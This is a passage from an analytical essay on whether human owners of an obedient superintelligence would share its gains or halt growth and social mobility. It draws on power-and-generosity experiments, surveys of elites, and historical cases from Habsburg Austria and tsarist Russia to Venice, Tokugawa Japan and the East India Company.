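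Herd's 90–99% is mainly an estimate of whether people would live well, not of whether the world would avoid stasis. His fairly good outcomes include a future locked into traditional values in which everyone is happy. He thinks a ruler is unlikely to keep the Earth in "conservative stasis" forever and leave the rest of the universe empty, but he bases this on his sense that people get bored or curious.

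cousin_it and Herd would both prefer not to build an obedient superintelligence, or to build one that follows human morality instead of one person's orders. They disagree about whether concentrating control or spreading it widely is the lesser evil if the AI will obey somebody. cousin_it would spread AI widely, and argues that the technology that lets someone make a virus in a basement also lets someone else cure it. Herd thinks this would work only if defence beat attack for every weapon that AI could invent. Otherwise, preventing disasters would require watching everyone who had the AI, and whoever did the watching would hold the concentrated power that spreading AI was meant to prevent.

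### What kind of person gains absolute power

Herd's premise about goodwill concerns most people, and the owner may not resemble them. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that people willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Davidson also thinks humans are more likely than AI to act from sadism or revenge, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

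Herd estimates that under 1% of people are plainly sadistic towards most others, but accepts that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. He puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1–10% for the individuals most likely to gain control. That chance depends heavily on how much ruthlessness helps someone gain control. If 1% of candidates are sadistic and each is ten times as likely to win as a candidate who is not, the winner has a 9% chance of being sadistic. If each is fifty times as likely, the chance is 34%. Herd's upper limit of 10% corresponds to an advantage of about eleven times.

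Nobody has measured this advantage, and it probably varies with the route to power. Caplan argues in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6* that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", and that prospects are bleak until the whole founding generation has died. With life extension, that generation might not die. A company founder who becomes powerful by selling useful software has been selected differently. Herd notes that people often gain power because others find them trustworthy and cooperative, although someone who only appeared trustworthy would gain it the same way.

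Davidson gives two reasons why the winner might behave better than this selection suggests. People with dark triad traits often do harm because it gets them something, and a world leader surrounded by abundance would have less to gain from it. He also thinks whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term aims than on how strongly they feel bound to cooperate and to respect law, property and freedom. The winner might then be generous with food, medicine and money but not with votes or independent courts. Such an owner would probably see little wrong with permanent rule and surveillance, as long as everyone was comfortable.

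### How change could stop without anyone choosing it

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of a series on the intelligence curse, describes a society that becomes static even if nobody, including its rulers, wants it to. Throughout history, outsiders with talent or energy have displaced established elites. The essay argues that AI able to replace human labour would remove nearly all the ways they have done this.

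Money alone has been a poor substitute for talent. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk started SpaceX, and Blue Origin was much better funded for most of its history. It now employs almost as many people as SpaceX, yet SpaceX has far outperformed it. Talented people are rare, hard for non-experts to recognize, and often care more about their work than their salary. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power could copy a talented AI, and the copies would work on whatever their owner chose.

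An investment fund could then launch hundreds of AI-run start-ups without needing to find human founders. The essay predicts that AI will end the era of human achievement in the hard sciences within a few years, and that the many ideologies AI generates will make it harder for any human thinker to stand out. Politics may change least, because voters will probably still want human politicians. Generals have rarely been able to take control of a great power by force since Napoleon. Modern armies need an industrial base that outsiders lack, though a rebel with cheap drones might be an exception.

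Redistribution could in principle reopen some of these routes, but according to *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality that the essay draws on, large reductions in inequality have almost never come from deliberate political choice. They have come from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. The essay's best case is a society like a richer, more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well on the proceeds of AI and important people owe their position to something a relative did before AI arrived.

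People could be rich enough to buy almost anything and still have no way into the group that makes the decisions. According to the essay, if American billionaires gave away 1% of their wealth, that wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take 16 years at one doubling a year, the rate Davidson expects for physical capital after full automation.

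The argument is fairly strong for people who start with no capital, but it doesn't rule out changes in rank among those who have some, since owners could still outgrow or rob one another. The essay describes the end of social mobility, which could happen even in an economy that doubles every year.

Social stasis could make economic stasis less likely. Rulers may block innovation because they fear it will help outsiders replace them, but this "political replacement effect" is weak when no outsider can do so. However, established owners rarely push for radical change, and a firm gains less than a newcomer would from making the firm's product obsolete. The owners might continue research but avoid inventions that would devalue what they already have.

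### Whether immortality makes rulers cautious

Luhar's stasis thesis relies partly on the idea that immortal owners would have too much to lose. The Ramsey rule implies that a longer horizon favours investment when growth is safe, so the argument depends on growth being dangerous, and on the kind of danger.

A very long life should make an owner less willing to risk death for a temporary benefit, but not necessarily for a permanent one. Building a new kind of reactor, for example, might endanger the owner once but make every later year of their life 1% better. That is worth doing if the risk of death is less than about 1%, whether the owner has 30 years left or 30,000, because the longer-lived owner has more to lose but also more years in which to enjoy the benefit. For a pleasure worth three months of extra life, however, an owner with 30 years left should accept a risk of up to 1 in 120,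 while one with 30,000 years left should accept only 1 in 120,000.

Luhar's claim is stronger if growth adds a risk that recurs every year. If an ordinary ruler has a 3% yearly chance of dying and growth adds 0.1 percentage points, expected remaining life falls from about 33 years to 32, which the ruler might hardly notice. If medicine had already cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, the same addition would halve expected remaining life from 1,000 years to 500. An owner who has eliminated most dangers therefore has good reason to care about the few that remain, which would include rebellion.

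But stopping research would also be dangerous, because the owner's existing technology might not be able to handle an asteroid, a new disease or a flaw in the AI itself. If research could halve a yearly risk of death of 0.1%, it would double the owner's expected life from 1,000 years to 2,000. As in the earlier example of a doubled lifespan, a perfectly patient owner would accept up to a 50% chance of dying in exchange. With 1% impatience a year, the acceptable risk falls to about 5%, which is still high for someone who is supposed to avoid danger.

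An immortal owner can also wait longer before adopting new technology. A ruler of 80 who wants a new drug has to take it soon, while one who doesn't age could test it on other people for a century. The owner could be just as patient with new weapons, new forms of AI and settlements in space. Ordinary people who lived through such a century might find it hard to tell the delay from stasis, even if the owner intended to continue development.

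Immortality might not make a ruler safer from colleagues. A commenter on the forum post *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* suggests that a cure for ageing could keep a single dictator in power indefinitely, and says that Stalin, Mao, Kim Il-Sung and Robert Mugabe all ruled until they died. In fact, Zimbabwe's army removed Mugabe in 2017, when he was 93, during a struggle over who would succeed him. Deputies of an ageing ruler can hope to inherit power, but deputies of an immortal ruler could take over only by getting rid of that ruler. An immortal ruler would therefore have reason to keep few human deputies and watch them closely.

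On balance, immortality gives owners more reason to be cautious than to stop growth. An immortal owner would probably slow down dangerous projects, spend heavily on medicine and defence, and monitor anyone who might become a threat. The argument that owners would stop growth altogether depends more on how little the very rich gain from further consumption than on how long they live.

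## Experiments and surveys on people with wealth and power

The theories covered so far make assumptions about what owners want. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions, mainly by giving students power over other students' money and by asking rich people what they want from government. The results are evidence about whether people with power share, whether they care about total output, and how they feel about limits on themselves.

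### Power over other people's money

For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how to divide points worth real money with followers sitting in the same room. By default, the leader got 220 points and each follower got 190. A leader could give up 10 points so that each follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points while the followers lost 60 in total. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points while the followers lost 180 in total, so taking extra points always reduced the combined total for the leader and followers.

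Leaders had one or three followers, and three or four options. Bendahan and colleagues count having more followers or more options as having more power, because a powerful person affects more people and has more choice about what happens to them. The leaders earned between $12 and $21 for about 15 minutes.

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues reused the design at another European university for *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The two experiments gave these shares of leaders who took extra points (the Swiss figures are estimates from a statistical model):

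| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

Having more followers made the Swiss leaders greedier but had no clear effect on the others. The fourth option increased taking in both experiments. In the second, however, Giurge and colleagues had left out 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity, and when they included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that leaders may behave better when they can tell who their followers are.

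Bendahan's second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had agreed with. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students stated what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose taking extra. The researchers announced this result and then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each. All the leaders began with one follower. After five rounds, 72 of them gained two more followers, and after ten rounds those 72 could also take 150 points. Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra, 47% of those with constant power never did so in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those whose power grew. The stakes were higher than in the first experiment, with average earnings of $59.

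So most leaders broke the rule at least once even without extra power, and extra power made this more common. Bendahan and colleagues explain it with a simple model, in which a leader who takes an amount x receives

U = L + l·x − λ × max(x − n, 0)

In the researchers' model, a leader takes more than others consider fair if the gain from each extra unit is greater than the discomfort of taking it. The researchers assume that power reduces this discomfort, so that a powerful person feels less guilt about the same act.

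But the results may have a less sinister explanation. If breaking the rule at all feels as bad as losing 100 points, a leader would refuse to break it for 50 points but agree for 150, without any change in character. Extra followers also spread the harm, because when a leader takes 50 points, a single follower loses 60 but three followers lose only 20 each.

If power dulls guilt, an owner of superintelligence would have enough power that they might treat people badly even for little gain. If leaders only respond to temptation, an owner who already has nearly everything would have less reason to take more. But an owner could also take a little from each of several billion people, and the harm to any one of them would be easy to overlook.

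The leaders resembled owners with secure power in that their followers could not refuse, retaliate or find out who the leaders were. But the leaders held power for less than an hour before becoming ordinary students again. Because followers could not resist, leaders also had no reason to watch them or pay them to stay quiet, so the games provide no evidence about how much social control a frightened owner would want.

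These studies provide some evidence about generosity. In Giurge's experiment, 38% of leaders gave up points worth about 5% of their pay to help their followers, although nobody could reward them for it. Rapid growth would make it cheap to support everyone, so even fairly weak generosity might be enough to keep people comfortable.

Some people also value power for its own sake. In a game designed by the economists Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman, a substantial share of players gave up some of their own pay to control someone else's. *Allure of Power* (2025) adapts this game to separate the appeal of deciding who gets what, the appeal of having more discretion and the appeal of being recognized as the person in charge. If AI owners have similar tastes, they might refuse to share power even when sharing it would make them richer. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such tastes would act like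 a larger rent from holding power and make owners more likely to block a technology that threatened their power.

### Whether a good character protects against power

Experiments that assign power at random show how it affects the average student, but the owners of advanced AI will not be average. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports that people who felt powerful acted more selfishly if their "moral identity" was weak and less selfishly if it was strong. Moral identity is how important being caring, fair or generous is to someone's sense of self.

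Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* describes an experiment in which 102 undergraduates wrote an essay about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each then took between 0 and 10 points from a shared pool of 500. More points meant a better chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if the students took too many, the pool would run out and nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Those who had written about power took about 7.5 if their moral identity was weak and 5.5 if it was strong. Similarly, in a survey of 173 working adults, more assertive people were more likely to admit cheating their employer if their moral identity was weak, and less likely if it was strong.

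This would be good news if the eventual owner had a strong moral identity, but the evidence is weak. Participants only remembered having power, and they may have guessed what the researchers expected. Many experiments that use small cues to change people's behaviour have also failed to replicate. Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders real power and measured honesty as a personality trait. Honest leaders took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of additional power.

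Bendahan's team did find that power affected leaders with high testosterone more than twice as strongly as those with low testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a 2018 experiment with 206 people that also looked at testosterone. The researchers told every participant that they had earned the best leadership score, but made only half of them "boss" with control over rewards. They concluded that power leads to misuse by making people more narcissistic. If so, an owner's character before gaining power would be an imperfect guide to their behaviour afterwards.

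The wider literature doesn't support a simple rule that power corrupts. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants, and found no significant average effect of temporary power on helping, giving and cooperating. It made little difference whether researchers gave people a position of power or asked them to remember having one.

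Whether powerful people were more or less generous depended on whether other people could see the behaviour. They were more generous by 0.75 standard deviations when it was visible, a fairly large effect, and less generous by 0.37 when it wasn't, although the second estimate was not quite statistically significant. Only 23 of the 106 results came from studies that specified visibility. Several entries in the data table also list a negative effect with a confidence interval entirely above zero, so some of the signs may be wrong.

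If the pattern is real, an owner might give generously in public and still be ruthless in decisions nobody sees. Owners could also choose what the public sees, especially if they controlled the media. But *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status*, a 2025 study, found contrary evidence by separating power (control over others) from status (their respect). People in high-power roles were more willing than those in high-status roles to help others even when it would hurt their own reputation. Among another 150 participants, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game, and those who felt higher in status gave away less. On this evidence, an owner anxious about being admired might be more dangerous than one who was merely powerful.

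Experiments therefore offer little support for the idea that secure power makes people kinder, or that it inevitably makes them cruel. That disagreement is mostly about whether power makes people better or worse over time, and the experiments were too short for participants to change in that way.

### How future elites weigh equality against output

An owner who takes a large share might still want the total to grow. To study this preference, economists let people divide money with a stranger and vary the cost of giving. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2014), in *The Distributional Preferences of Americans*, fitted each person's choices to a standard formula:

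U = [α·s^ρ + (1 − α)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here s is what the participant keeps and o is what the other person receives. The weight α is ½ for someone who treats both people equally and 1 for someone who is completely selfish. A participant with a positive ρ cares more about efficiency (a larger total) than equality, and one with a negative ρ cares more about equality.

Suppose a participant who weighs both people equally has $12. If each dollar the other person receives costs the participant $1, they spend $6 on the other person. If each dollar received costs $2 instead, a participant focused on equality spends more than $6, because otherwise the other person would get very little. One who cares only about equality spends $8, so that both people end up with $4. A participant focused on efficiency spends less than $6, because giving is now wasteful. But if each dollar received costs only 50 cents,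 the participant focused on efficiency spends more than $6 and may end up with less than the other person.

Fisman and colleagues found that about as many Americans care mainly about equality as about efficiency. In a study published in *Science*, they and the legal scholar Daniel Markovits then compared 208 Yale Law School students, many of whom could expect powerful careers, with a general sample of 309 Americans aged 40 or younger. The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015) reports that almost 80% of the Yale students favoured efficiency, compared with just under 50% of the general sample. The Yale students were also more selfish, even though Democrats outnumbered Republicans among them by more than ten to one. Berkeley undergraduates fell between the two groups on efficiency, favouring it by about three to two, according to Boston University.

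These preferences may partly come from education. *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Markovits and Kariv, 2009) compared Yale law students who had been randomly assigned to their first-term teachers. Students whose teachers emphasized traditional economics cared more about efficiency and their own payoff than students whose teachers drew on the humanities. If a few months of teaching can shift preferences, an owner's advisers, human or AI, might also change how much the owner shares.

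The difference between elites and other people is less certain. A later study failed to replicate it, and its researchers argued that the original groups may have differed because they followed different procedures. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, avoided some of these problems by asking future elites to divide money between other people. This removes self-interest, so their choices show what they consider fair.

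Preuss and colleagues recruited 271 MBA students at Cornell during compulsory classes. Pairs of online workers had competed for $6, and the winner initially received all of it. In some pairs the better worker won, while in others a coin flip decided. The students could then move money from the winner to the loser. Preuss and colleagues measured the remaining inequality on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (the winner keeps everything). They compared the results with an average from four representative samples of Americans.

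| How the winner was chosen | MBA students | Other Americans | Loser's share of $6 (MBA students / other Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.43 | 0.29 | About $1.71 / $2.13 |
| Better performance | 0.61 | 0.57 | About $1.17 / $1.29 |

The gap is modest, at 42 cents after a coin flip and 12 cents after a contest of skill. The difference was larger when each dollar taken from a lucky winner gave the loser only 50 cents. The MBA students then allowed inequality to rise by another 0.21 points, while earlier studies of ordinary Americans found almost no response to such waste.

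Efficiency-minded elites may oppose redistribution partly because taxes discourage work, so they might become more willing to share once machines did all the work. They would probably still keep the larger part, since the MBA students left lucky winners well ahead even when redistribution cost nothing.

These students' preference for efficiency is also some evidence against the stasis thesis, because stopping growth would forgo an enormous amount of output. But none of them had to choose between a larger economy and their own position. In Bendahan's game, leaders could raise their own income by reducing the total payout, and most of those with the greatest power did so.

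### What rich people and technology founders want

Being richer than average doesn't seem to make people much less generous. *Social class and prosociality* (Wu et al., 2025) combined 1,106 results from 471 studies. People of higher social class were slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta-analysis*). One explanation is that they can better afford to, which would apply even more strongly to the owner of an automated economy. But the higher-class people in such studies are mostly better-off members of the public, such as comfortable professionals, and it is risky to extrapolate from them to someone who owns most of the world.

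The very rich are harder to survey, and their political views seem less generous. For *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (2013), Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area, whose average wealth was about $14 million. Only 17% thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52% of the public, and 35% thought it should spend whatever was necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87%. The richest respondents, those with at least $40 million, seemed even more conservative, but there were very few of them.

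These people did want the government to spend more on infrastructure and scientific research. Olson would expect this from people who receive a large share of any growth. They were wary of economic regulation and of paying for others, which suggests that they would use AI for growth if they could keep most of the gains.

A 2023 study by Alain Cohn and others, cited by Preuss and colleagues, found that Americans in the top 5% by income or wealth were less averse to inequality than the general population. This matches the MBA results, although the top 5% includes millions of households that have little power over anyone.

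Technology founders are closer to the likely owners of advanced AI than other rich people are. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) surveyed more than 600 founders and executives of technology companies. Most supported higher taxes on the rich and generous social programmes, but they opposed much government regulation of business and wanted trade unions to have less influence. Few other wealthy people combine these views. Computer science students at Stanford leaned the same way, so the founders may have held these views before they had companies to protect.

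This survey fits the three aims most closely. Founders with these views would probably allow rapid technological change and fund a generous basic income, but resist giving citizens or governments the power to stop them. They might see unions, inspectors and kill switches as obstacles to the growth that funds the basic income. They would resemble the ruler Davidson describes, who is generous with material goods but not with control.

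Still, the founders gave up nothing by supporting a tax in a survey, and they answered as citizens with one vote each. Unlike a voluntary gift, a tax that everyone in their position has to pay doesn't put them behind their competitors. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and someone who supported a higher income tax then might feel differently about a tax that took away control of an AI company.

Researchers have rarely surveyed AI company staff, founders and investors about sharing AI's gains, using it for surveillance or slowing its development. The closest large survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Katja Grace and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. More than half thought both authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, but the respondents disagreed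 about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

Many of these researchers worked at universities, and few would decide how a superintelligence was used. Their concern about surveillance could still restrain an owner who needed them to build the system, because they could refuse the work or quit. They would lose this influence once AI could do their work.

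## Historical cases: elites facing new technology, and companies that governed

Experiments with students involve small sums and last about an hour. Emperors, sultans and merchant oligarchs had far more to lose, and several held back changes that would probably have made their countries richer. Others promoted industry as fast as they could, sometimes only a few years after their predecessors had resisted it.

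### Railways and factories under the Habsburgs and the tsars

Francis I of Austria came to the throne in 1792, the year before French revolutionaries guillotined his aunt, Marie Antoinette, and he spent much of his reign trying to prevent a revolution at home. When officials brought him plans for a steam railway, he refused "lest revolution might come into the country". His government also discouraged large factories, because it expected factory workers to spread revolutionary ideas and preferred to keep people on the land. Austria's first steam railway opened in 1837, two years after his death. His chancellor, Metternich, continued much the same policy until revolution drove him from office in 1848.

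Acemoglu and Robinson see this as a case of the political replacement effect. The nobility had another reason to resist, because it lived off land and feudal dues that a new regime could easily take away.

But the emperor's words may exaggerate what his government did. A horse-drawn railway opened in stages during his reign, and the economic historians David Good and John Komlos argue that Austrian industry was growing steadily well before 1848. If they are right, the court slowed industry but came nowhere near stopping it. The court also failed to prevent the revolution of 1848. Imperial forces defeated the rebels by the summer of 1849, and the restored absolutist government then promoted industry.

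Nicholas I of Russia faced an attempted coup by army officers as soon as he became tsar in 1825. His government feared that factories would gather discontented workers in the cities, that railways would let them move around, and that schools would produce opponents of the monarchy. His finance minister, Kankrin, complained that railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age".

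Russia built at least two railway lines under Nicholas, although Acemoglu and Robinson write that it built only one. A short line ran to the palace at Tsarskoe Selo, and a long one ran from St Petersburg to Moscow. Nicholas ordered the long line against the advice of several ministers, so he did not object to every railway, and a line between the two main cities could carry troops as well as passengers.

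Britain, France and their allies then defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56. Nicholas died during the war, and his successor, Alexander II, concluded that a backward country could not defend itself. Russia had about 1,000 kilometres of railway track in 1855 and more than 20,000 by 1880. Alexander also freed the serfs in 1861 and introduced Western-style courts.

How much of this was due to the defeat is debatable. In 1856 Alexander told the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to be abolished from below. He feared the population as Nicholas had, but he had come to think that inaction was more dangerous than reform.

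Nicholas's fears had some basis. Industrialization created the workers who went on strike in 1902 and 1903 and took part in the revolution of 1905. Another revolution ended the monarchy in 1917, but defeat in the First World War was a major cause, so nobody can say whether the dynasty would have lasted longer without factories.

### Whether the Ottomans suppressed printing

Gutenberg was printing by about 1450, but nobody printed a book in Ottoman Turkish in Istanbul until 1729. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the delay to the sultans' need for religious scholars, who persuaded people that the sultan had a right to rule and to tax them. In the sixteenth century, for example, the chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud ruled that the tithe, literally a tenth of the harvest, could lawfully be as much as half.

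These scholars taught in person, and a student needed a teacher's approval to pass a text on. Printed books would have let people learn without them. In the model Coşgel and colleagues use, a ruler's revenue is total output multiplied by the share the ruler can collect. Suppose printing raised output from 100 to 110 but, by weakening the scholars, cut the share the sultan could collect from 20% to 17%. Revenue would fall from 20 to 18.7, so the sultan would be better off without the press.

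Guns had the opposite effect. They helped the sultan conquer new territory and made it easier to tax the people there. The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and their elite infantry, the janissaries, began using them within a few decades. A general dislike of new technology is therefore unlikely to explain the delay in printing.

The evidence that the Ottoman sultans banned printing is weak. Many histories mention an edict of 1485, renewed in 1515, that made printing punishable by death, but nobody has found a copy. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) describes the ban as a rumour that began in early modern Europe and that Ottoman writers adopted in the nineteenth century. Ann Blair's 2023 tribute to Schwartz traces the rumour to an unsupported claim made in 1584.

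Coşgel and colleagues know that the edict is doubtful, but think that some severe restriction must have existed. Jewish printers had a press in Istanbul by 1493 and Armenians had one in the 1560s, so the skills were available, and the sultan's permission of the 1720s reads as if it lifted a prohibition. But *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes tax receipts printed from blocks in Arabic script in the 1690s. The government may have ordered them, or they may be forgeries.

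Religious scholars may not have been hostile either. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that they checked texts for the first official press and that members of their profession later helped revive it. Coşgel and colleagues would reply that by then the sultans had less to lose, because a few families had taken over the top religious posts, corruption had damaged the scholars' reputation, and local notables had become an alternative source of support.

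Few books appeared even after the sultan gave permission. İbrahim Müteferrika, who ran the new press, published 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, and only 16 more appeared by the end of the century. If a ban had been holding back a large demand, many more should have followed. But Müteferrika's permit was exclusive and did not cover the main religious subjects, which might have sold best, so this is not a clean test. Sabev (2025), in *The Müteferrika Press*, adds that scholars still debate whether its founders ever wanted to print religious books. All this makes printing a weaker example of deliberate suppression than its fame suggests.

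The overthrow of Sultan Selim III is better evidence that Ottoman rulers had reason to fear change. In 1792 and 1793 he began to reform the army and the taxes that paid for it, mainly because of the threat from Russia. The janissaries and other established groups united against him and deposed him in 1807, with the approval of the chief religious authority. His eventual successor, Mahmud II, could carry out similar reforms only after destroying the janissaries in 1826. In both cases, the opposition came from people the sultan relied on to govern.

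### How Venice closed its ruling class

The rulers of medieval Venice blocked newcomers rather than a technology. The city depended on long-distance trade, and a contract called the colleganza let even poor men take part. One partner put up the money, the other made the voyage, and they shared the profit. Some of the travellers became rich and won seats on the Great Council, the city's parliament.

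*International Trade and Institutional Change* (Puga and Trefler, 2014) uses the names of 8,178 council members to measure how quickly this happened. Of the 162 families with seats in the early 1260s, 47 had none by the mid-1290s. By then, 50 new families, most of them merchants, held 13% of the seats. Even some of the most powerful old families were losing influence.

In 1297 the council voted to let a committee controlled by older families decide who could join. Further laws meant that by 1323 only men whose fathers and grandfathers had belonged could take a seat. The share of families dropping out of the council each year fell from 1.2% to 0.14%. By the early 1330s the new nobility had also shut everyone else out of the most profitable trade.

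Because the oligarchs had chosen stability, they needed social control when some of the losers rebelled. In 1300 a commoner named Boccono forced his way into the council chamber with 11 companions, apparently to kill some of the members, and the authorities hung their bodies in St Mark's Square. An armed uprising in 1310 failed partly because a storm kept its two columns from coordinating. Within a month the council had set up the Council of Ten to hunt down the rebels, and the Ten grew into a secret service with its own police.

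Puga and Trefler also model when such a closure is safe for the council. Suppose each council member counts for as much as four outsiders in a fight, because the council commands the state's forces. If the poorest half of the city stays out of the fight because they had no hope of a seat anyway, the council can close once it includes 10% of the population, enough to match the 40% who lose by it. Restricting trade hurts the poor too, so the council would then need 20% of the population to hold off the other 80%. This explains why the council admitted many newly rich merchants before it restricted trade.

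By the same arithmetic, if obedient machines made each of their owners a match for a million outsiders, about 8,000 owners could exclude the rest of humanity without having to buy anyone's support.

Historians disagree about what drove the closure. An older tradition, often called the myth of Venice, holds that the nobles governed selflessly and that 1297 was not a major break. Others attribute the revolts to personal grudges or feuds between clans. The closure was never complete. In 1381 Venice ennobled 30 families that had helped in a war against Genoa, and from 1646 it sold noble status to pay for a war with the Ottomans. The republic lasted until Napoleon conquered it in 1797. A closed elite can evidently survive for centuries, although Venice kept trading and its manufacturing grew.

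### Japan and South Korea under foreign threat

The Tokugawa shoguns, who governed Japan from 1603, came closest of these rulers to making stability their main aim. They took power after a long period of civil war, and their main threat was the daimyo, regional lords with their own armies. The shoguns severely restricted foreign trade and kept out missionaries, partly because both could have strengthened a rival lord.

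Britain's victory over China in 1842 and the arrival of an American fleet in 1853 made this policy impossible to sustain. The shogunate began buying modern weapons and building shipyards, but its opponents overthrew it in 1868 in the name of the Meiji emperor. The new government abolished the lords' domains, built railways and factories, and left much of industry to a few families with close ties to officials. In 1876 it ended the hereditary stipends of the samurai, the warrior class to which most of its leaders belonged. Many samurai rebelled the next year, and an army of conscripts defeated them.

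Some historians emphasize how commercial Japan had already become under the shoguns, which would make 1868 less of a turning point. Others think either side would have modernized the country if it had won the civil war. Even so, the people who gained most from modernization were not those who had blocked it. Opening the country did cost the Tokugawa their power, consistent with the political replacement effect.

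General Park Chung Hee took power in South Korea in a coup in 1961, eight years after the war with communist North Korea ended in an armistice. His government took control of the banks and gave cheap loans to companies that met export targets. After the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971, Park promoted steel, shipbuilding, machinery and chemicals, partly so the country could make its own weapons. Output per person more than tripled during his rule.

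Park combined growth with extensive social control. His intelligence agency watched students, trade unionists and politicians, and a new constitution in 1972 let him stay in office indefinitely. In October 1979 the head of that agency shot him dead during a dispute over how to handle protests. Another general took over, but mass demonstrations in 1987 forced the regime to accept direct presidential elections.

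Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the threat of communism influenced attitudes to development in South Korea and Taiwan. North Korea's leaders also felt surrounded by enemies, but they put the country's resources into weapons while its economy fell behind. How much credit Park deserves for South Korea's growth is still disputed, because land reform, the spread of schooling and American aid began before he took power.

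### When fear slowed change and foreign danger restarted it

In these cases, rulers most often held back change because they feared losing power at home, and most often resumed it because of danger from abroad. Austria was an exception, since it changed course after a revolution at home. Foreign danger was also not always enough to make modernization succeed. Selim III had reason to modernize but lacked the strength to impose reform on the janissaries, and China tried to build modern industry after European powers defeated it, with limited success.

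Rulers sometimes allowed change even without a foreign threat. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that Britain's landed aristocracy did little to resist industry because many of its members had money in other businesses and their political position was fairly secure. Aristocrats remained powerful in government for about a century after industry took off.

Most of these rulers were also selective about technology. The Ottomans wanted guns, and Nicholas wanted a railway to Moscow. They worried about technology that might educate, enrich or unite their opponents. By analogy, the owners of a superintelligence would be more likely to keep certain tools from everyone else than to stop research altogether.

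The Tokugawa case is the most worrying precedent for a world where advanced AI has only one owner. The shoguns kept their system going for more than two centuries, until foreign warships arrived. A sole owner of advanced AI would never face a comparable outside rival.

The historical evidence has a serious weakness because scholars chose the cases after they knew how each one had turned out. Acemoglu and Robinson explain American industrialization by strong political competition and British industrialization by weak competition, and they place Austria and Russia in between. Nobody measured how secure these rulers were before looking at what they did. For China and the Ottoman Empire, Acemoglu and Robinson consider both that the rulers were secure but would have lost that security by innovating, and that they were insecure all along. The theory is so flexible that it could fit many other histories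 too.

A more important difference is that all these rulers needed people. When the rulers of Russia and Japan felt threatened, they had to find soldiers, factory workers and clerks. Ending serfdom let Russia train a large army reserve, and Japan introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873. An AI owner facing the same kind of danger could build more machines instead of freeing or educating people.

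### The East India Company

The closest precedent for private owners who governed is the East India Company, which English merchants founded in 1600 to trade with Asia. Gautam Mukunda compares today's AI companies with it in a 2026 Bloomberg column. The Company minted coins, ran courts and collected taxes, and its soldiers swore loyalty to it rather than to the Crown. Mukunda puts its army at about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's, but that figure is from the nineteenth century, after decades of conquest. In 1763 the army had fewer than 20,000 soldiers.

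The East India Company became a government in 1765, when the Mughal emperor, whom it had defeated the year before, granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The rains failed in 1769, and Mukunda writes that the Company raised taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least one million people and perhaps ten million.

The range is so wide because nobody had counted the population. The higher figure comes from Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor in 1772 and reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Some later historians think the worst mortality was confined to certain districts and prefer a total nearer one million. Historians also disagree about how much taxation worsened the famine, since the drought would have killed many people under any government. Hastings admitted that the Company had used force to collect more tax in 1771 than it had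 in 1768, before the famine.

Olson's stationary bandit should not behave this way. The Company's legal power over Bengal was secure enough, but the individuals who used that power did not expect to hold it for long. Shareholders could sell at any time, and officials in Bengal mostly hoped to go home rich within a few years. The Company paid higher dividends during the famine and just after it, until it ran short of cash in 1772 and had to ask the British government for a loan.

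The East India Company taxed Bengali peasants heavily because its income came from the crops they grew. An AI owner whose machines produced everything would not need such people. The owner would therefore have less reason to keep them alive, but would also gain little by taking their crops.

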